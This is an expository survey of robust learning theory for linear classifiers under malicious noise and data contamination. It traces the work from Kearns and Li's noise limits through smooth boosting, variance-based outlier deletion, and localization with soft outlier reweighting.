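# Learning linear classifiers from contaminated data by reweighting the training examples

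## Linear classifiers and the ways training data can be corrupted

A linear classifier sorts things into two classes by multiplying each of their numerical features by a fixed coefficient, adding the results, and checking whether the total is positive or negative. For example, a spam filter might score the words of a message and block it when the total passes a threshold. A training algorithm chooses the coefficients by looking for values that correctly classify a collection of labelled examples. Even a few bad examples can make the coefficients very inaccurate. Bad examples can come from faulty equipment, careless labelling, or someone who corrupts the data to make the classifier fail, which is known as data poisoning.

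The two obvious defences are either to delete suspicious-looking examples before training or to keep every example but multiply its influence by a weight between 0 and 1. The theory of both has roots in the 1980s, and its main question is how large a share of bad examples an algorithm can tolerate and still produce a good classifier.

### Halfspaces, margin and hinge loss

An object's features form a vector x of d real numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. A halfspace is a linear classifier that labels x by the sign of the inner product w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where the direction w is also a vector of d real numbers. The points where w·x = 0 form a flat surface through the origin, called a hyperplane, with the label +1 on one side and −1 on the other. Appending a constant feature 1 to every x allows thresholds other than zero. The product y(w·x) is positive exactly when the halfspace classifies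 the example (x, y) correctly.

In the theory, a true halfspace w* labels every clean example correctly, and an unknown distribution D generates the clean points. The clean error of a halfspace w is the probability that w mislabels a fresh point from D, so corrupted examples don't count toward it. The margin γ is the smallest distance from a clean point to the true hyperplane. If w* has length 1, then y w*·x ≥ γ for every clean example (x, y). Whether a margin is large depends on the scale of the points. A margin of 0.1 is large when the points have length 1 and tiny when they have length 100.

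On clean data, linear programming finds a good halfspace efficiently, because each example contributes one linear inequality, y w·x > 0. If some examples are corrupted, there may be no w that satisfies every inequality, and finding the w that violates the fewest is NP-hard in the worst case, as Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*. The usual alternative, which support vector machines use, is to minimise a convex function, most often the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), summed over the examples. The hinge loss is zero when y w·x is at least 1 and rises linearly as y w·x falls below that. Convexity makes the minimum easy to find, but the loss on a misclassified point grows without bound with its distance from the hyperplane, so one distant misclassified point can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. The reweighted hinge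 loss multiplies each term by a factor q_i between 0 and 1.

The definition of success comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Given a target error ε and a failure probability δ, an algorithm PAC-learns halfspaces if, for every w* and every D, it takes a large enough sample and with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably") outputs a classifier with clean error at most ε ("approximately correct"). It is efficient if its running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ. Many later results cover only a family of distributions, such as Gaussians, instead of every D.

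### Three adversaries

Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, dropped the assumption that every example is correct. The noise model in that paper is now called malicious noise, and Kearns and Li developed its theory in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (conference version 1988, full version 1993). In this model, a biased coin toss determines the source of each example. With probability 1 − η the algorithm receives a clean example from D, and with probability η, called the noise rate, an adversary supplies any point with any label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows w*, D and the algorithm's internal state, but not the future coin tosses.

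The coin determines which draws the adversary controls, so the remaining clean examples are still a fair sample from D. This no longer holds in *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002), where the adversary sees the entire clean sample before choosing a fraction η of it to replace with arbitrary examples. Recent papers often call this bounded contamination. In the original version, the number of replacements follows a binomial distribution; Klivans and colleagues cap it at ηn in a sample of n, and their results cover both versions.

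Suppose 1,000 examples include ten close to the true hyperplane, and only these ten determine its position. At η = 1%, the contamination adversary can remove all ten. Under malicious noise at the same rate, each of the ten is lost with probability 1%, so the adversary removes an average of 0.1 of them.

The terminology varies between papers. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines an intermediate "strong" malicious noise, in which coin tosses still choose which examples are corrupted but the adversary sees the whole sample before replacing them. Kearns and Li remarked that their results still hold if the adversary may alter a fixed fraction of the sample in any manner, and some authors use "malicious noise" to mean a fixed-fraction version. The important difference is whether the adversary chooses which clean examples are lost. Whether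 the number of corrupted examples is fixed or random matters little. In a sample of 1,000 at η = 1%, the coin tosses give ten corrupted examples on average and usually between 4 and 16.

Under adversarial label noise, the adversary may flip up to a share η of the labels, but every point x is still drawn from D. Unlike a malicious adversary, it cannot plant a point far outside the data, but it can choose which examples to corrupt, for instance by flipping every label in one small region. No test that looks only at the points can detect this corruption. Bounded contamination allows the adversary both to plant points and to choose which examples to corrupt. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) distinguishes two ways to score an algorithm under label noise: against the true labels, which gives the clean error defined above, or against the corrupted ones. For classifiers that give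 each point a fixed label, the best achievable error is about 2η against the true labels and about η against the corrupted ones. Randomized classifiers can reach about η on either score.

Blanc and colleagues found that how much an adversary gains from being able to remove examples depends on what one assumes about D. If an efficient algorithm reaches error ε under malicious noise for every distribution, they can convert it into one with error about ε(1 − η) + η under bounded contamination at the same rate. This works because removing clean examples amounts to changing D, and the original algorithm works for the changed distribution too. The argument fails when the distribution is fixed. In that setting, under a standard cryptographic assumption, they constructed for any r a class of functions for which efficient algorithms tolerate r times as much malicious noise as contamination. These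 classes are artificial and are not halfspaces, but they exist, so a malicious-noise guarantee for a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian, does not automatically carry over to bounded contamination.

The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms whose output stays the same when one adds both (x, +1) and (x, −1) to the sample. A malicious adversary can then use one slot to cancel a clean example by adding a copy with the opposite label. Minimising the hinge loss does not quite have this property. The contradictory pair adds a constant 2 to the loss while |w·x| ≤ 1, but adds 1 + |w·x| when |w·x| > 1, which pulls w back towards zero.

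### How much noise an algorithm can tolerate

Papers state their guarantees in two ways. Some fix the target error ε and give the noise tolerance, which is the largest noise rate η at which the algorithm still reaches ε. Kearns and Li do this, as does Shen (2025) in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*. Others fix η and bound the error that the algorithm reaches. Klivans and colleagues, for example, give bounds of the form η + ε, where ε is an extra error that shrinks with more data. A constant noise tolerance, in the first style, is a strong guarantee because the algorithm can handle the same share of corrupted data however small the target error is.

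No algorithm has that property without assumptions on D. Kearns and Li proved that the noise tolerance is below ε/(1 + ε), whatever the running time and sample size. Their proof uses four points, because in their model the learner requests positive and negative examples separately. Two points are enough when there is a single source of examples.

Consider two candidate halfspaces in the plane, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both label v = (1, 0) as +1, but they disagree on u = (0, 1). Let the clean data consist of v with probability 1 − ε and u with probability ε. The adversary makes every corrupted example a copy of u with the wrong label, which is −1 if the true direction is (1, 1) and +1 if it is (1, −1). For ε = 0.1 and 1,100 examples, 100 of them corrupted, the sample contains on average 900 copies of v, 100 copies of u labeled +1 and 100 labeled −1, whichever direction is true.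 More data or computation therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. Any classifier mislabels u in one of them, and its clean error there is at least ε. The two labels of u are equally frequent on average when the corruption rate η satisfies η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε), about 9.1% here. An adversary with a higher rate can produce the same balance by leaving some of the examples it controls clean.

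Both candidate halfspaces have a margin of about 0.71 on points of length 1, so a large margin alone does not avoid the limit. However, the construction needs a clump of clean points, making up a fraction ε of the data, whose labels the rest of the sample does not determine. Shen's constant noise tolerance relies on both a margin and the dense pancake condition, which rules out such clumps.

Solving the same limit for ε shows that no fixed classifier can guarantee a clean error below η/(1 − η) under malicious noise. (Under bounded contamination the figure is 2η.) A classifier that tosses a coin at u does better, since it is wrong there only half the time, whichever label is correct. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999), reduced the error to 6/7 of the deterministic limit with samples of reasonable size. Blanc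 reduced it to half the limit, which is optimal. The resulting classifiers are random mixtures of majority votes among up to seven halfspaces, so they are no longer halfspaces themselves. Blanc also shows that the advantage of randomness comes entirely from single points that carry a lot of probability, as u does here.

If running time does not matter, an algorithm can come close to the limit, tolerating a noise rate of order ε, by an argument of Kearns and Li. At a noise rate below ε/4, a classifier with clean error ε or more disagrees with a random example from the noisy source with probability at least 3ε/4, while the true classifier disagrees with probability at most ε/4. In a large enough sample, then, the true classifier disagrees with at most a share ε/2 of the examples, and any classifier that does so has clean error below ε. Finding such a classifier is the hard part, and for halfspaces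 it runs into the NP-hardness mentioned above.

Their efficient method takes any algorithm that learns from s clean examples and runs it on many small batches. If η is at most ln s / s, a batch of s examples is entirely clean with probability at least about 1/s². Among some 2s² ln(3/δ) batches, at least one will very probably be clean and yield a good classifier. The method then tests all the resulting classifiers on a further sample and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. For halfspaces, s is of order d/ε, so the method tolerates a noise rate of order ε/d, up to logarithmic factors. With s = 1,000, roughly the size for 100 features and a target error of 10%, it tolerates a noise rate of 0.7%, against a limit of 9.1%, and needs millions of batches. It relies on drawing a clean batch rather than identifying the bad examples, and its tolerance is only a logarithmic factor above 1/s,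 the rate at which a batch of s examples would often be clean anyway.

### Ten bad points in a thousand

A small example on a line shows what goes wrong with the hinge loss and how weights repair it. There is one feature, so x and w are single numbers. Take 990 clean examples with yx = 1 and 10 corrupted ones with yx = −200, a noise rate of 1%. Any positive w labels all the clean examples correctly. The total hinge loss is

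990 · max(0, 1 − w) + 10 · max(0, 1 + 200w).

Between w = −1/200 and w = 1, both terms are positive. There the clean examples contribute −990 to the slope of the total loss, and the corrupted ones contribute 10 × 200 = 2,000. The total loss therefore falls as w decreases, until the corrupted examples' loss reaches zero at w = −1/200. The total loss at that point is about 995, compared with 2,010 at w = 1. Because the minimiser is negative, it mislabels every clean point.

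Now suppose we choose the weights before fitting the classifier. The average of x² over the 1,000 examples is about 401, of which the clean points contribute about 1 and the ten corrupted points contribute the rest. We require the weighted average, the sum of q_i x_i² divided by 1,000, to be at most 2. If the clean points keep weight 1, the corrupted points can have a weight of at most 1,010/400,000, or about 0.0025 each. Their combined force then drops from 2,000 to about 5, and the minimiser returns to w = 1, which labels every clean point correctly.

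In this example, the algorithm does not need to identify the clean points. Suppose it may pick any weights that obey the cap and add up to at least 990. Let C be the total weight on the clean points and B the total weight on the corrupted points. Then C + B ≥ 990 and C + 40,000B ≤ 2,000, so B < 0.026. Every permitted choice of weights therefore limits the corrupted points to a force of about 5, against almost 990 from the clean points.

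Deleting every point with |x| above 10 would have worked just as well, since only clean examples would remain. The corrupted points here are easy to find because they lie 200 times as far out as any other point. An adversary who can use more than one feature need not make them so obvious.

Suppose the clean points follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 10,000 dimensions. Nearly all of them have length close to 100, but a typical clean point extends only about 1 along any fixed direction. The adversary again controls 1% of the sample and places its points at 100w*, where w* has length 1, with the label −1. These points are no longer than the clean ones, so no cut-off on length can remove them without also removing many clean points. At w = 0, the clean examples push w along w* with an average force of about 0.8 each, and the corrupted ones push the other way with a force of 100 each. The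 average force per example is 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 100, or about −0.2. With a large sample, the minimiser again points almost opposite to w* and mislabels nearly every clean point. The corrupted points raise the average of (w*·x)² to about 101, compared with 1 for clean data. But the algorithm is not given w*, so a cap on this average helps only if it holds in every direction at once.

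## Capping the weight of each example in boosting, 2001 to 2011

An early way to use weights against malicious noise was to cap the weight of each example in boosting, a method that already reweights its training data. This approach did not involve variance.

### Why ordinary boosting favours corrupted examples

Boosting builds an accurate classifier out of many poor ones. Schapire (2002), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, gives the example of a spam filter. The rule "if the phrase 'buy now' occurs, predict spam" misses most spam, but it beats random guessing. A weak learner is an algorithm that finds such rules for any weighting of the examples it receives. Its advantage β is the amount by which it beats guessing, so the weighted error is at most 1/2 − β. The best-known booster, AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, works as follows on m examples:

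1. Give every example the weight 1/m.
2. Run the weak learner on the weighted examples and compute the weighted error e of the classifier it returns.
3. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by √((1 − e)/e), divide the other weights by the same number, and rescale so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then let the weak classifiers vote, each with strength ½ ln((1 − e)/e).

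The final vote mislabels at most a fraction exp(−2β²T) of the training examples, so its training error falls quickly even when β is small. This happens because the third step makes the weak learner concentrate on the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong.

Reasonable classifiers often misclassify corrupted examples. Suppose ten examples in 1,000 have false labels and every weak classifier has a weighted error of 40%. After rescaling, a misclassified example gains 25% in weight per round. If the classifiers misclassify all ten corrupted examples every round, the share of the total weight on these examples grows from 1% to about 9% after ten rounds. The update rule does not distinguish them from clean examples that are hard to classify, which gain weight in the same way.

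Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, measured the effect of wrong labels on nine data sets. With the original labels, AdaBoost on decision trees was significantly better than a single tree on six data sets and tied on three. After Dietterich changed 20% of the labels at random, AdaBoost was significantly better on three and worse on six. He also compared AdaBoost with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample and ignores the mistakes of earlier trees. Bagging was worse than AdaBoost on five data sets and better on none with the original labels, but better on six and worse on none with the noisy labels. Dietterich's explanation was that AdaBoost puts large weights on a few noisy examples. The results are consistent with that explanation but test it only indirectly, because they compare the accuracy of whole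 methods.

### Servedio's smooth boosting

*Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003; first presented in 2001) starts from the following calculation. Suppose a weak learner still works when corrupted examples hold up to 10% of the total weight, and 1% of the m examples are corrupted. If the booster gives some examples a weight of 20/m, the corrupted ones may hold 20% of the total, and the weak learner may fail. If no example's weight exceeds 10/m, the corrupted ones hold at most 10%, whichever examples they are.

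Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, keeps a weight M_j between 0 and 1 and a running score N_j for each example j, starting with M_j = 1 and N_j = 0. After each round it adds y_j h(x_j) − θ to N_j, where h is the new weak classifier, with outputs between −1 and 1, and θ is a small target margin, about β/2. It then sets M_j to 1 if N_j is negative and to (1 − β)^(N_j/2) otherwise, so an example loses weight as the weak classifiers get it right by more than the target. The weak learner trains on the weights divided by their sum. The algorithm stops when that sum falls below κm, where κ is the desired training error, and outputs the sign of the average of the weak classifiers.

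While the algorithm runs, each raw weight is at most 1 and the raw weights sum to at least κm, so no example has more than 1/(κm) of the total weight. If a fraction η of the examples are corrupted, together they have at most η/κ of the total weight. Any example that the final average mislabels has a score of at most zero, and so a raw weight of 1. The raw weights sum to less than κm when the algorithm stops, so the final average mislabels fewer than κm examples. Setting κ to a fixed fraction of the target error ε gives a cap of order 1/(εm).

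SmoothBoost caps the weight of every example, clean or corrupted, without identifying the corrupted ones. A corrupted example that most weak classifiers misclassify will usually keep the maximum raw weight of 1 to the end. The guarantee depends on the corrupted examples being too few to matter at that weight.

Servedio proves that no booster can have a much tighter cap. If a booster kept every weight below 1/(64κm), one could use it to build an algorithm that reaches error ε at noise rate 2ε on a certain four-point problem. That would contradict Kearns and Li's limit of ε/(1 + ε) on the noise rate.

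### From the weak learner's advantage to a noise tolerance

For halfspaces, Servedio uses a weak learner that simply averages. Assume that all points have length at most 1 and that the clean ones have margin γ. The learner computes z, the weighted average of the vectors y_j x_j, and predicts with the direction of z. A clean example contributes at least γ to the inner product w*·z per unit of weight. A corrupted example can contribute as little as −1. If the corrupted examples hold a share b of the weight, then

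w*·z ≥ (1 − b)γ − b.

If b ≤ γ/4, the right-hand side is at least γ/2, so the weak classifier's advantage is at least γ/4. The cap gives b ≤ η′/κ, where η′ is the share of corrupted examples in the sample, so boosting succeeds if η′ ≤ κγ/4. Servedio sets κ = ε/4, which requires η′ ≤ εγ/16. The noise rate is limited to εγ/32 to allow for chance fluctuations in the sample. The tolerance has a factor of ε because of the cap and a factor of γ because one corrupted point can cancel 1/γ clean ones.

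With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and 100,000 examples, the tolerated noise rate is about 0.03%, or 31 corrupted examples on average, and the proof covers up to 62. No example has more than 40/100,000 of the weight, so 62 corrupted examples have at most 2.5%. The clean examples contribute at least 0.0975 to w*·z, and the corrupted ones subtract at most 0.025.

A tolerance of 0.03% is far below the limit of 9.1%, but the bound doesn't depend on the number of features d, unlike the order ε/d that Kearns and Li obtained efficiently. With 10,000 features and a margin of 0.01, the bound is of order ε/100 instead of ε/10,000. Shen points out that this advantage disappears at a margin of 1/d. The number of examples needed is of order 1/(εγ)², up to logarithmic factors.

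The Perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, also tolerates noise without capping weights. It goes through the examples one at a time and adds yx to w whenever w mislabels x. With K corrupted examples it makes on the order of 1/γ² + K/γ mistakes, and a standard conversion turns this into a PAC algorithm with essentially the same noise tolerance and sample size as Servedio's. Boosting is more general because the same argument works for any weak learner that tolerates some noise. If the weak learner handles malicious noise at rate η₀ for every distribution, smooth boosting gives an accurate learner that handles a rate of order η₀ε. Blanc and colleagues extended this to bounded contamination using their conversion between the two noise models, and the weak learner still only has to handle malicious noise.

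### What the cap costs

SmoothBoost may need many more rounds than AdaBoost. Its bound is about 2/(κβ²) rounds, against ln(1/κ)/(2β²) for AdaBoost. With κ and β both 0.025, as in the example above, the bounds are about 130,000 and 3,000 rounds. In the 2001 version of the paper, Servedio asked whether a booster with the same cap could match AdaBoost's dependence on κ. A later smooth booster matches it, according to *QuantumBoost* (2025).

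The number of examples is harder to reduce. If the weak learner needs m examples, existing smooth boosters need on the order of m/β². In *The sample complexity of smooth boosting*, Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) proved that for some classes of functions no algorithm, however slow, can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Their hard class contains majority votes over about 1/β² unknown functions, each of which depends on its own block of the input and takes about m bits to describe. Learning the vote to 99% accuracy requires a large part of the information describing all these functions, and hence about m/β² examples. A weak learner needs only m, because it can guess each unknown function by copying the label of the whole vote, which is slightly correlated with each function, and then combine the guesses.

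If the weak learner works for every distribution, and not only for smooth ones, order m/β examples are enough. But the known method that achieves m/β is inefficient, and efficient boosters of both kinds use order m/β² examples, so this doesn't mean that AdaBoost needs fewer examples in practice. The lower bound is about boosting in general and does not show that learning halfspaces with a margin takes that many examples.

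### Random halfspaces and a slightly higher tolerance

The corrupted examples must hold less weight than the weak learner's advantage, so a weak learner with a larger advantage would let boosting tolerate more noise. Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, found one that generates its candidates without looking at the data, by drawing k directions uniformly at random and taking the majority vote of the k halfspaces.

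With probability 2^(−k), all k directions are within 90 degrees of w*. Given that, each halfspace labels any particular clean point correctly with probability at least 1/2 + γ/π, because the margin keeps the point away from the true hyperplane. The errors of the k halfspaces on that point are independent, so a majority vote increases the advantage from order γ to order γ√k. A larger k would increase the advantage further, but the chance of drawing k such directions falls exponentially. With k about log(1/γ), the chance of a useful vote is at least of order γ², so the algorithm can feasibly draw enough votes to find one.

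The algorithm tests the candidate votes on examples drawn according to the current weights and keeps the best. Corrupted examples can affect only this test, where they change a candidate's measured error by at most their total weight. With a smooth booster, that weight is of order η/ε. Keeping it below the advantage gives a noise tolerance of order εγ√log(1/γ). Ignoring constants, the extra factor √log(1/γ) is about 2 at a margin of 0.01 and below 4 at a margin of one in a million. The final classifier is a weighted vote of majority votes, and Long and Servedio left open whether a single halfspace could do as well.

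### The limit for convex losses

The more consequential result in the same paper is a lower bound. It applies to every algorithm that minimizes a sum of φ(y w·x) instead of the number of misclassified examples, where φ is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The algorithm may also add a standard penalty on the size of w. For any such φ, and for ε and γ up to 1/8, Long and Servedio constructed data with margin γ on which the algorithm almost always fails to reach the target error at noise rate 16εγ, whatever the sample size.

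When the sample is very small, the algorithm fails for lack of data even without noise. The interesting case needs only two features. The true direction is w* = (√(1 − γ²), γ), and there are two clean points, both with label +1:

- a rare point, very close to (γ, 0), with probability 2ε;
- a common point, (0, 1), with probability 1 − 2ε.

The adversary's examples all have the label −1. Half are copies of (1, 0). The other half are copies of (0, 1), and these ensure that the loss has a minimum.

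Only the rare point and (1, 0) affect the first coordinate of w. Let ε and γ both be 0.1, so that the noise rate is 16%. A sample of 1,000 examples then contains, on average, 168 copies of the rare point and 80 of (1, 0). When the first coordinate of w is zero, φ has the same slope for all of them, so each example exerts a force proportional to its first coordinate. The clean copies of the rare point push the coordinate up with a force of about 168 × 0.1 = 17, and the corrupted copies of (1, 0) push it down with a force of 80. Because the loss is convex, its minimum lies at a negative value of the coordinate, and the classifier mislabels the rare point. Its clean error is therefore at least 20%, twice the target. The argument uses only the slope of φ at zero, so it holds whatever the shape of φ, and it also covers the hinge loss, which is not differentiable everywhere.

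The theorem assumes that all examples have equal weight in the sum. Choosing the weights from the data would help in this instance. The average squared first coordinate is about 0.002 for clean data and about 0.08 for the contaminated sample, so capping the weighted variance would sharply reduce the weight of (1, 0). However, a margin alone allows clean data to have a large variance in some directions, and corrupted points could go undetected there.

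The later methods that exceed the εγ bound therefore also assume something about the distribution of the clean points. In Shen's comparison, Awasthi, Balcan and Long reached a tolerance of order ε without a margin, for log-concave data with equal variance in every direction. Talwar reached order γ with the ordinary hinge loss by assuming both a margin and dense pancakes, and Shen reached a constant tolerance by adding weights to this approach. The construction above violates the dense pancake condition for small ε, because a thin slab around the rare point can contain as little as a 2ε share of the clean data. Smooth boosting also gained from such assumptions when Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) combined it with a separate step that looks for outliers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

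## From deleting high-variance points to weighting them, 2009 to 2023

If the clean points have a small variance in every direction, a large variance in some direction must come from corrupted points. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) used this observation in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* to design an algorithm that deletes the points responsible for the large variance. Later algorithms gave those points small weights instead. They also stopped treating all clean points alike, which proved at least as important.

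### Deleting along the direction of largest variance

In the simplest case the clean points are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, so the average of (w·x)² is 1/d for every direction w of length 1. Averaging the vectors yx gives a good classifier here, because every clean one has a positive component along w* and the other components cancel. An adversary does most damage to this average when all its points pull the same way, but that also raises the variance along the direction of the pull. The algorithm takes m examples and looks for such coordination:

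1. Find the unit vector w with the largest average of (w·x)². This is the top eigenvector of the sum of the matrices xxᵀ.
2. If that average is below 10 ln m / d, go to step 4.
3. Delete every example with (w·x)² ≥ 10 ln m / d and return to step 1.
4. Output the average of yx over the remaining examples.

When step 3 runs, the squares (w·x)² add up to at least 10m ln m / d. Clean points contribute at most 2m/d of this, and corrupted points below the cut-off contribute at most 5m ln m / d, since they make up at most half of the sample. Corrupted points beyond the cut-off must therefore contribute at least 4m ln m / d. Each contributes at most 1 because its length is 1, so every pass deletes at least 4m ln m / d corrupted points. Clean points rarely lie beyond the cut-off in any direction, and a pass deletes at most 6d ln m of them. With 10,000 features and a billion examples, each pass deletes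 at least 8.3 million corrupted points and at most 1.2 million clean ones.

The corrupted points run out after at most about d/ln m passes, so the algorithm deletes on the order of d² clean points in total, a negligible share if m is much larger than d².

### Where deletion loses accuracy

The algorithm's error is of order √(η ln m), plus two terms that vanish as the sample grows. One of these two terms accounts for clean points deleted by mistake, so for large samples those deletions add almost no error. The √(η ln m) term comes from the corrupted points that the algorithm fails to delete.

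If a share η of the points is corrupted and the average of (w·x)² over the whole sample is at most V, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the corrupted points can shift the average of yx along w by at most √(ηV). With V = 10 ln m / d, this bound is √(10η ln m / d). The clean points contribute a component of order 1/√d in the direction of w*. The ratio of the shift to this component determines the angle between the output and w*, and for the uniform distribution the error is proportional to that angle. Reaching error ε therefore requires η to be at most of order ε²/log(d/ε).

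In the earlier example with 10,000 Gaussian features, the corrupted points raised the variance along w* to about 101 times its clean value. Dividing the points by 100 puts them almost on the unit sphere, so the algorithm applies. With a billion examples, its cap is 207 times the clean variance, so it deletes nothing, and the direction of the average is almost opposite to w*.

A tighter cap helps only up to a point. Even if the cap were twice the clean variance, an adversary with a 1% share could place its points at ten times the typical extent of the clean data, in a direction perpendicular to w*. The output would then tilt by about 7 degrees and mislabel 4% of clean points. With a share of 0.01%, the adversary could go out to 100 times the typical extent, and the error would be about 0.4%, or 40 times the noise rate. The error falls only with the square root of η because a smaller corrupted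 share can lie farther out.

Log-concave data are harder. Klivans, Long and Servedio assume that the data are isotropic, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Even without noise, the average of yx may be a poor classifier for such data, so they use it only as a weak learner inside smooth boosting, after a similar deletion step. The boosting weights can raise the corrupted share from η to η/ε. They can also concentrate on clean points close to the true hyperplane, where the average of |w*·x| may be as small as ε/8. Because log-concave tails can be longer than Gaussian ones, the cap on the variance is of order log²(d/ε). The corrupted points can then shift the weighted average of yx by order log(d/ε)·√(η/ε), which has to stay below order ε. Squaring both sides gives a tolerance of order ε³/log²(d/ε).

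Both tolerances depend on the dimension d only through a logarithm. Kalai and colleagues' tolerance, the best earlier one for the uniform distribution, fell in proportion to the fourth root of d. But no algorithm can tolerate a noise rate much above ε, and for small ε both new tolerances were still far below that limit.

### Localization: working in a narrowing band

*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) closed the gap up to a constant factor for isotropic log-concave data. Its algorithm works in rounds, each using only points near the boundary of the current guess. Balcan, Broder and Zhang had used this idea, called localization, in 2007 to reduce the number of labels a learner needs.

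Let u be the current guess, a vector of length 1, and suppose that w* lies within a distance r of it. The new guess must also lie within r of u. Any two directions that close to u disagree mostly on points near u's hyperplane, so if b is a large enough multiple of r, the points with |u·x| > b contribute almost nothing to the error of any candidate. The band |u·x| ≤ b contains a share of order b of the clean data. A classifier with a small constant error rate inside the band therefore has an overall error of a small constant times b, which is enough to place w* within r/2 of the new guess. The next round halves b and r, and after about log(1/ε) rounds the overall error is at most ε. For ε = 0.1%, this takes ten rounds.

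The adversary can respond by placing all its points in the band. Suppose the data are Gaussian and the noise rate is 0.4%. A band with b = 0.1 contains 8% of the clean points, so the corrupted points make up about 5% of the points in it. With b = 0.01, the band contains 0.8% of the clean points, and the corrupted points make up a third of the total. The last band contains a share of the clean points of order ε, so the corrupted points stay a small minority in every round as long as η is below a small constant times ε.

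In each round the algorithm minimises a rescaled hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x/τ), with τ proportional to b. Without rescaling, nearly every point in a narrow band would count as too close to the boundary, and the loss would be nearly the same for good and bad candidate classifiers.

Awasthi and colleagues also analyse their method with only some of its parts. Minimising a hinge loss once, with a well-chosen scale, tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order ε²/√d. Adding the rounds and the rescaling improves this to about ε/√d. If the adversary can change only labels, a sharper analysis of the variance inside the band raises the tolerable rate to order ε, without any treatment of outliers. Under malicious noise, the adversary can also plant points with very large norm in the band, and the weights limit their influence.

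### The program for the weights

Let S be the set of points that fall in the band in some round. The algorithm looks for a weight q(x) for each point such that

- every q(x) lies between 0 and 1;
- the average of q(x) over S is at least 1 − ξ;
- for every w of length at most 1 within distance r of u, the average of q(x)(w·x)² over S is at most σ².

Here ξ is a small constant, and σ² is a constant times b² + r². This procedure is called soft outlier removal. The conditions do not depend on the labels, so a corrupted example with an ordinary point and a false label can keep its full weight.

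The cap σ² is much tighter than the one in the deletion algorithm because it covers only directions near u. Write w = u + v, where v has length at most r. Inside the band, |u·x| is at most b, and v·x has a typical size of at most order r for a clean point, so (w·x)² averages at most a constant times (b² + r²). The clean points in the band form a pancake that is thin along u, and the candidate directions are all close to u. The cap therefore falls as the band narrows.

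If the corrupted share of S is at most ξ, the program has a solution with high probability. Setting q(x) = 1 for clean points and q(x) = 0 for corrupted ones satisfies the first two conditions. It also satisfies the third, because the clean points are a random sample from the band, and a large enough sample has nearly the right variance in every relevant direction. The algorithm cannot compute this solution, but any solution works, as in the one-feature example.

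The third condition is infinitely many conditions, one for each w. Each is linear in the weights, so the program is a linear program, and the ellipsoid method can solve it if there is a fast way to find a violated condition for any proposed weights. The algorithm looks for one by maximising the sum of q(x)(w·x)² over the allowed w. Without the restriction to directions near u, the solution would be the top eigenvector of the weighted sum of the matrices xxᵀ. With the restriction, known methods for quadratic functions on the intersection of two balls still solve the problem in polynomial time. If the maximum exceeds σ², the maximising w gives a violated condition. Otherwise the weights satisfy the third condition.

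In a round of the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian example with b = r = 0.1, the adversary now places its 5% share of the band at 100v, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to u. These points have the same length as the clean ones and lie exactly in the middle of the band. For w close to u + 0.1v, each corrupted point has (w·x)² of about 100, while the clean points average about 0.013. If the cap is twice the clean average and the clean points keep weight 1, the corrupted points can have a weight of at most about 0.003. Their average pull along v then drops from 5 to about 0.014, while the clean points can pull with up to about 0.65.

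### Why a square root no longer hurts

An adversary can choose less conspicuous positions, so the proof has to bound the effect of corrupted points wherever they are. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, call the result p(x), and let P be the total of p(x) over the corrupted points. For any w in the search region, the corrupted points contribute at most

P + (1/τ) · Σ p(x)|w·x| ≤ P + (1/τ) · √P · √(Σ p(x)(w·x)²)

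to the weighted hinge loss, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The sum on the left runs over the corrupted points and the one on the right over all points in S. The third condition of the program bounds the last square root by a constant times √(b² + r²). Since τ, b and r are all proportional to one another, the whole expression is at most P plus a constant times √P. P itself is at most the corrupted share of the band plus ξ, so it is small if η/ε and ξ are small.

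The weights also take some influence away from clean points, but at most a share ξ of the total. By the same inequality, this changes the clean points' loss only slightly, so the weighted loss is close to the loss on clean data for every candidate at once. The true direction w* has a small loss on clean data, because only points within τ of its hyperplane add to that loss and τ is a small fraction of b. The minimiser must therefore have a small loss too. Since each mislabelled point has a loss of at least 1, the minimiser mislabels only a small constant share of the clean points in the band.

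The square root that made deletion lose a factor of ε remains, but as √(η/ε) instead of √η. It now bounds an error rate that only has to be below some constant, so it lowers the noise tolerance by only a constant factor. The improvement from ε² to ε therefore comes mainly from localization. The weights make the localized argument work when the adversary can plant points.

The algorithm achieves a tolerance of order ε, independent of the dimension, and outputs a single halfspace. A preliminary version lost a logarithmic factor for log-concave data, which a better variance bound later removed. Because the weights depend only on the points, the algorithm needs labels only for a small subset drawn with probabilities p(x). The number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

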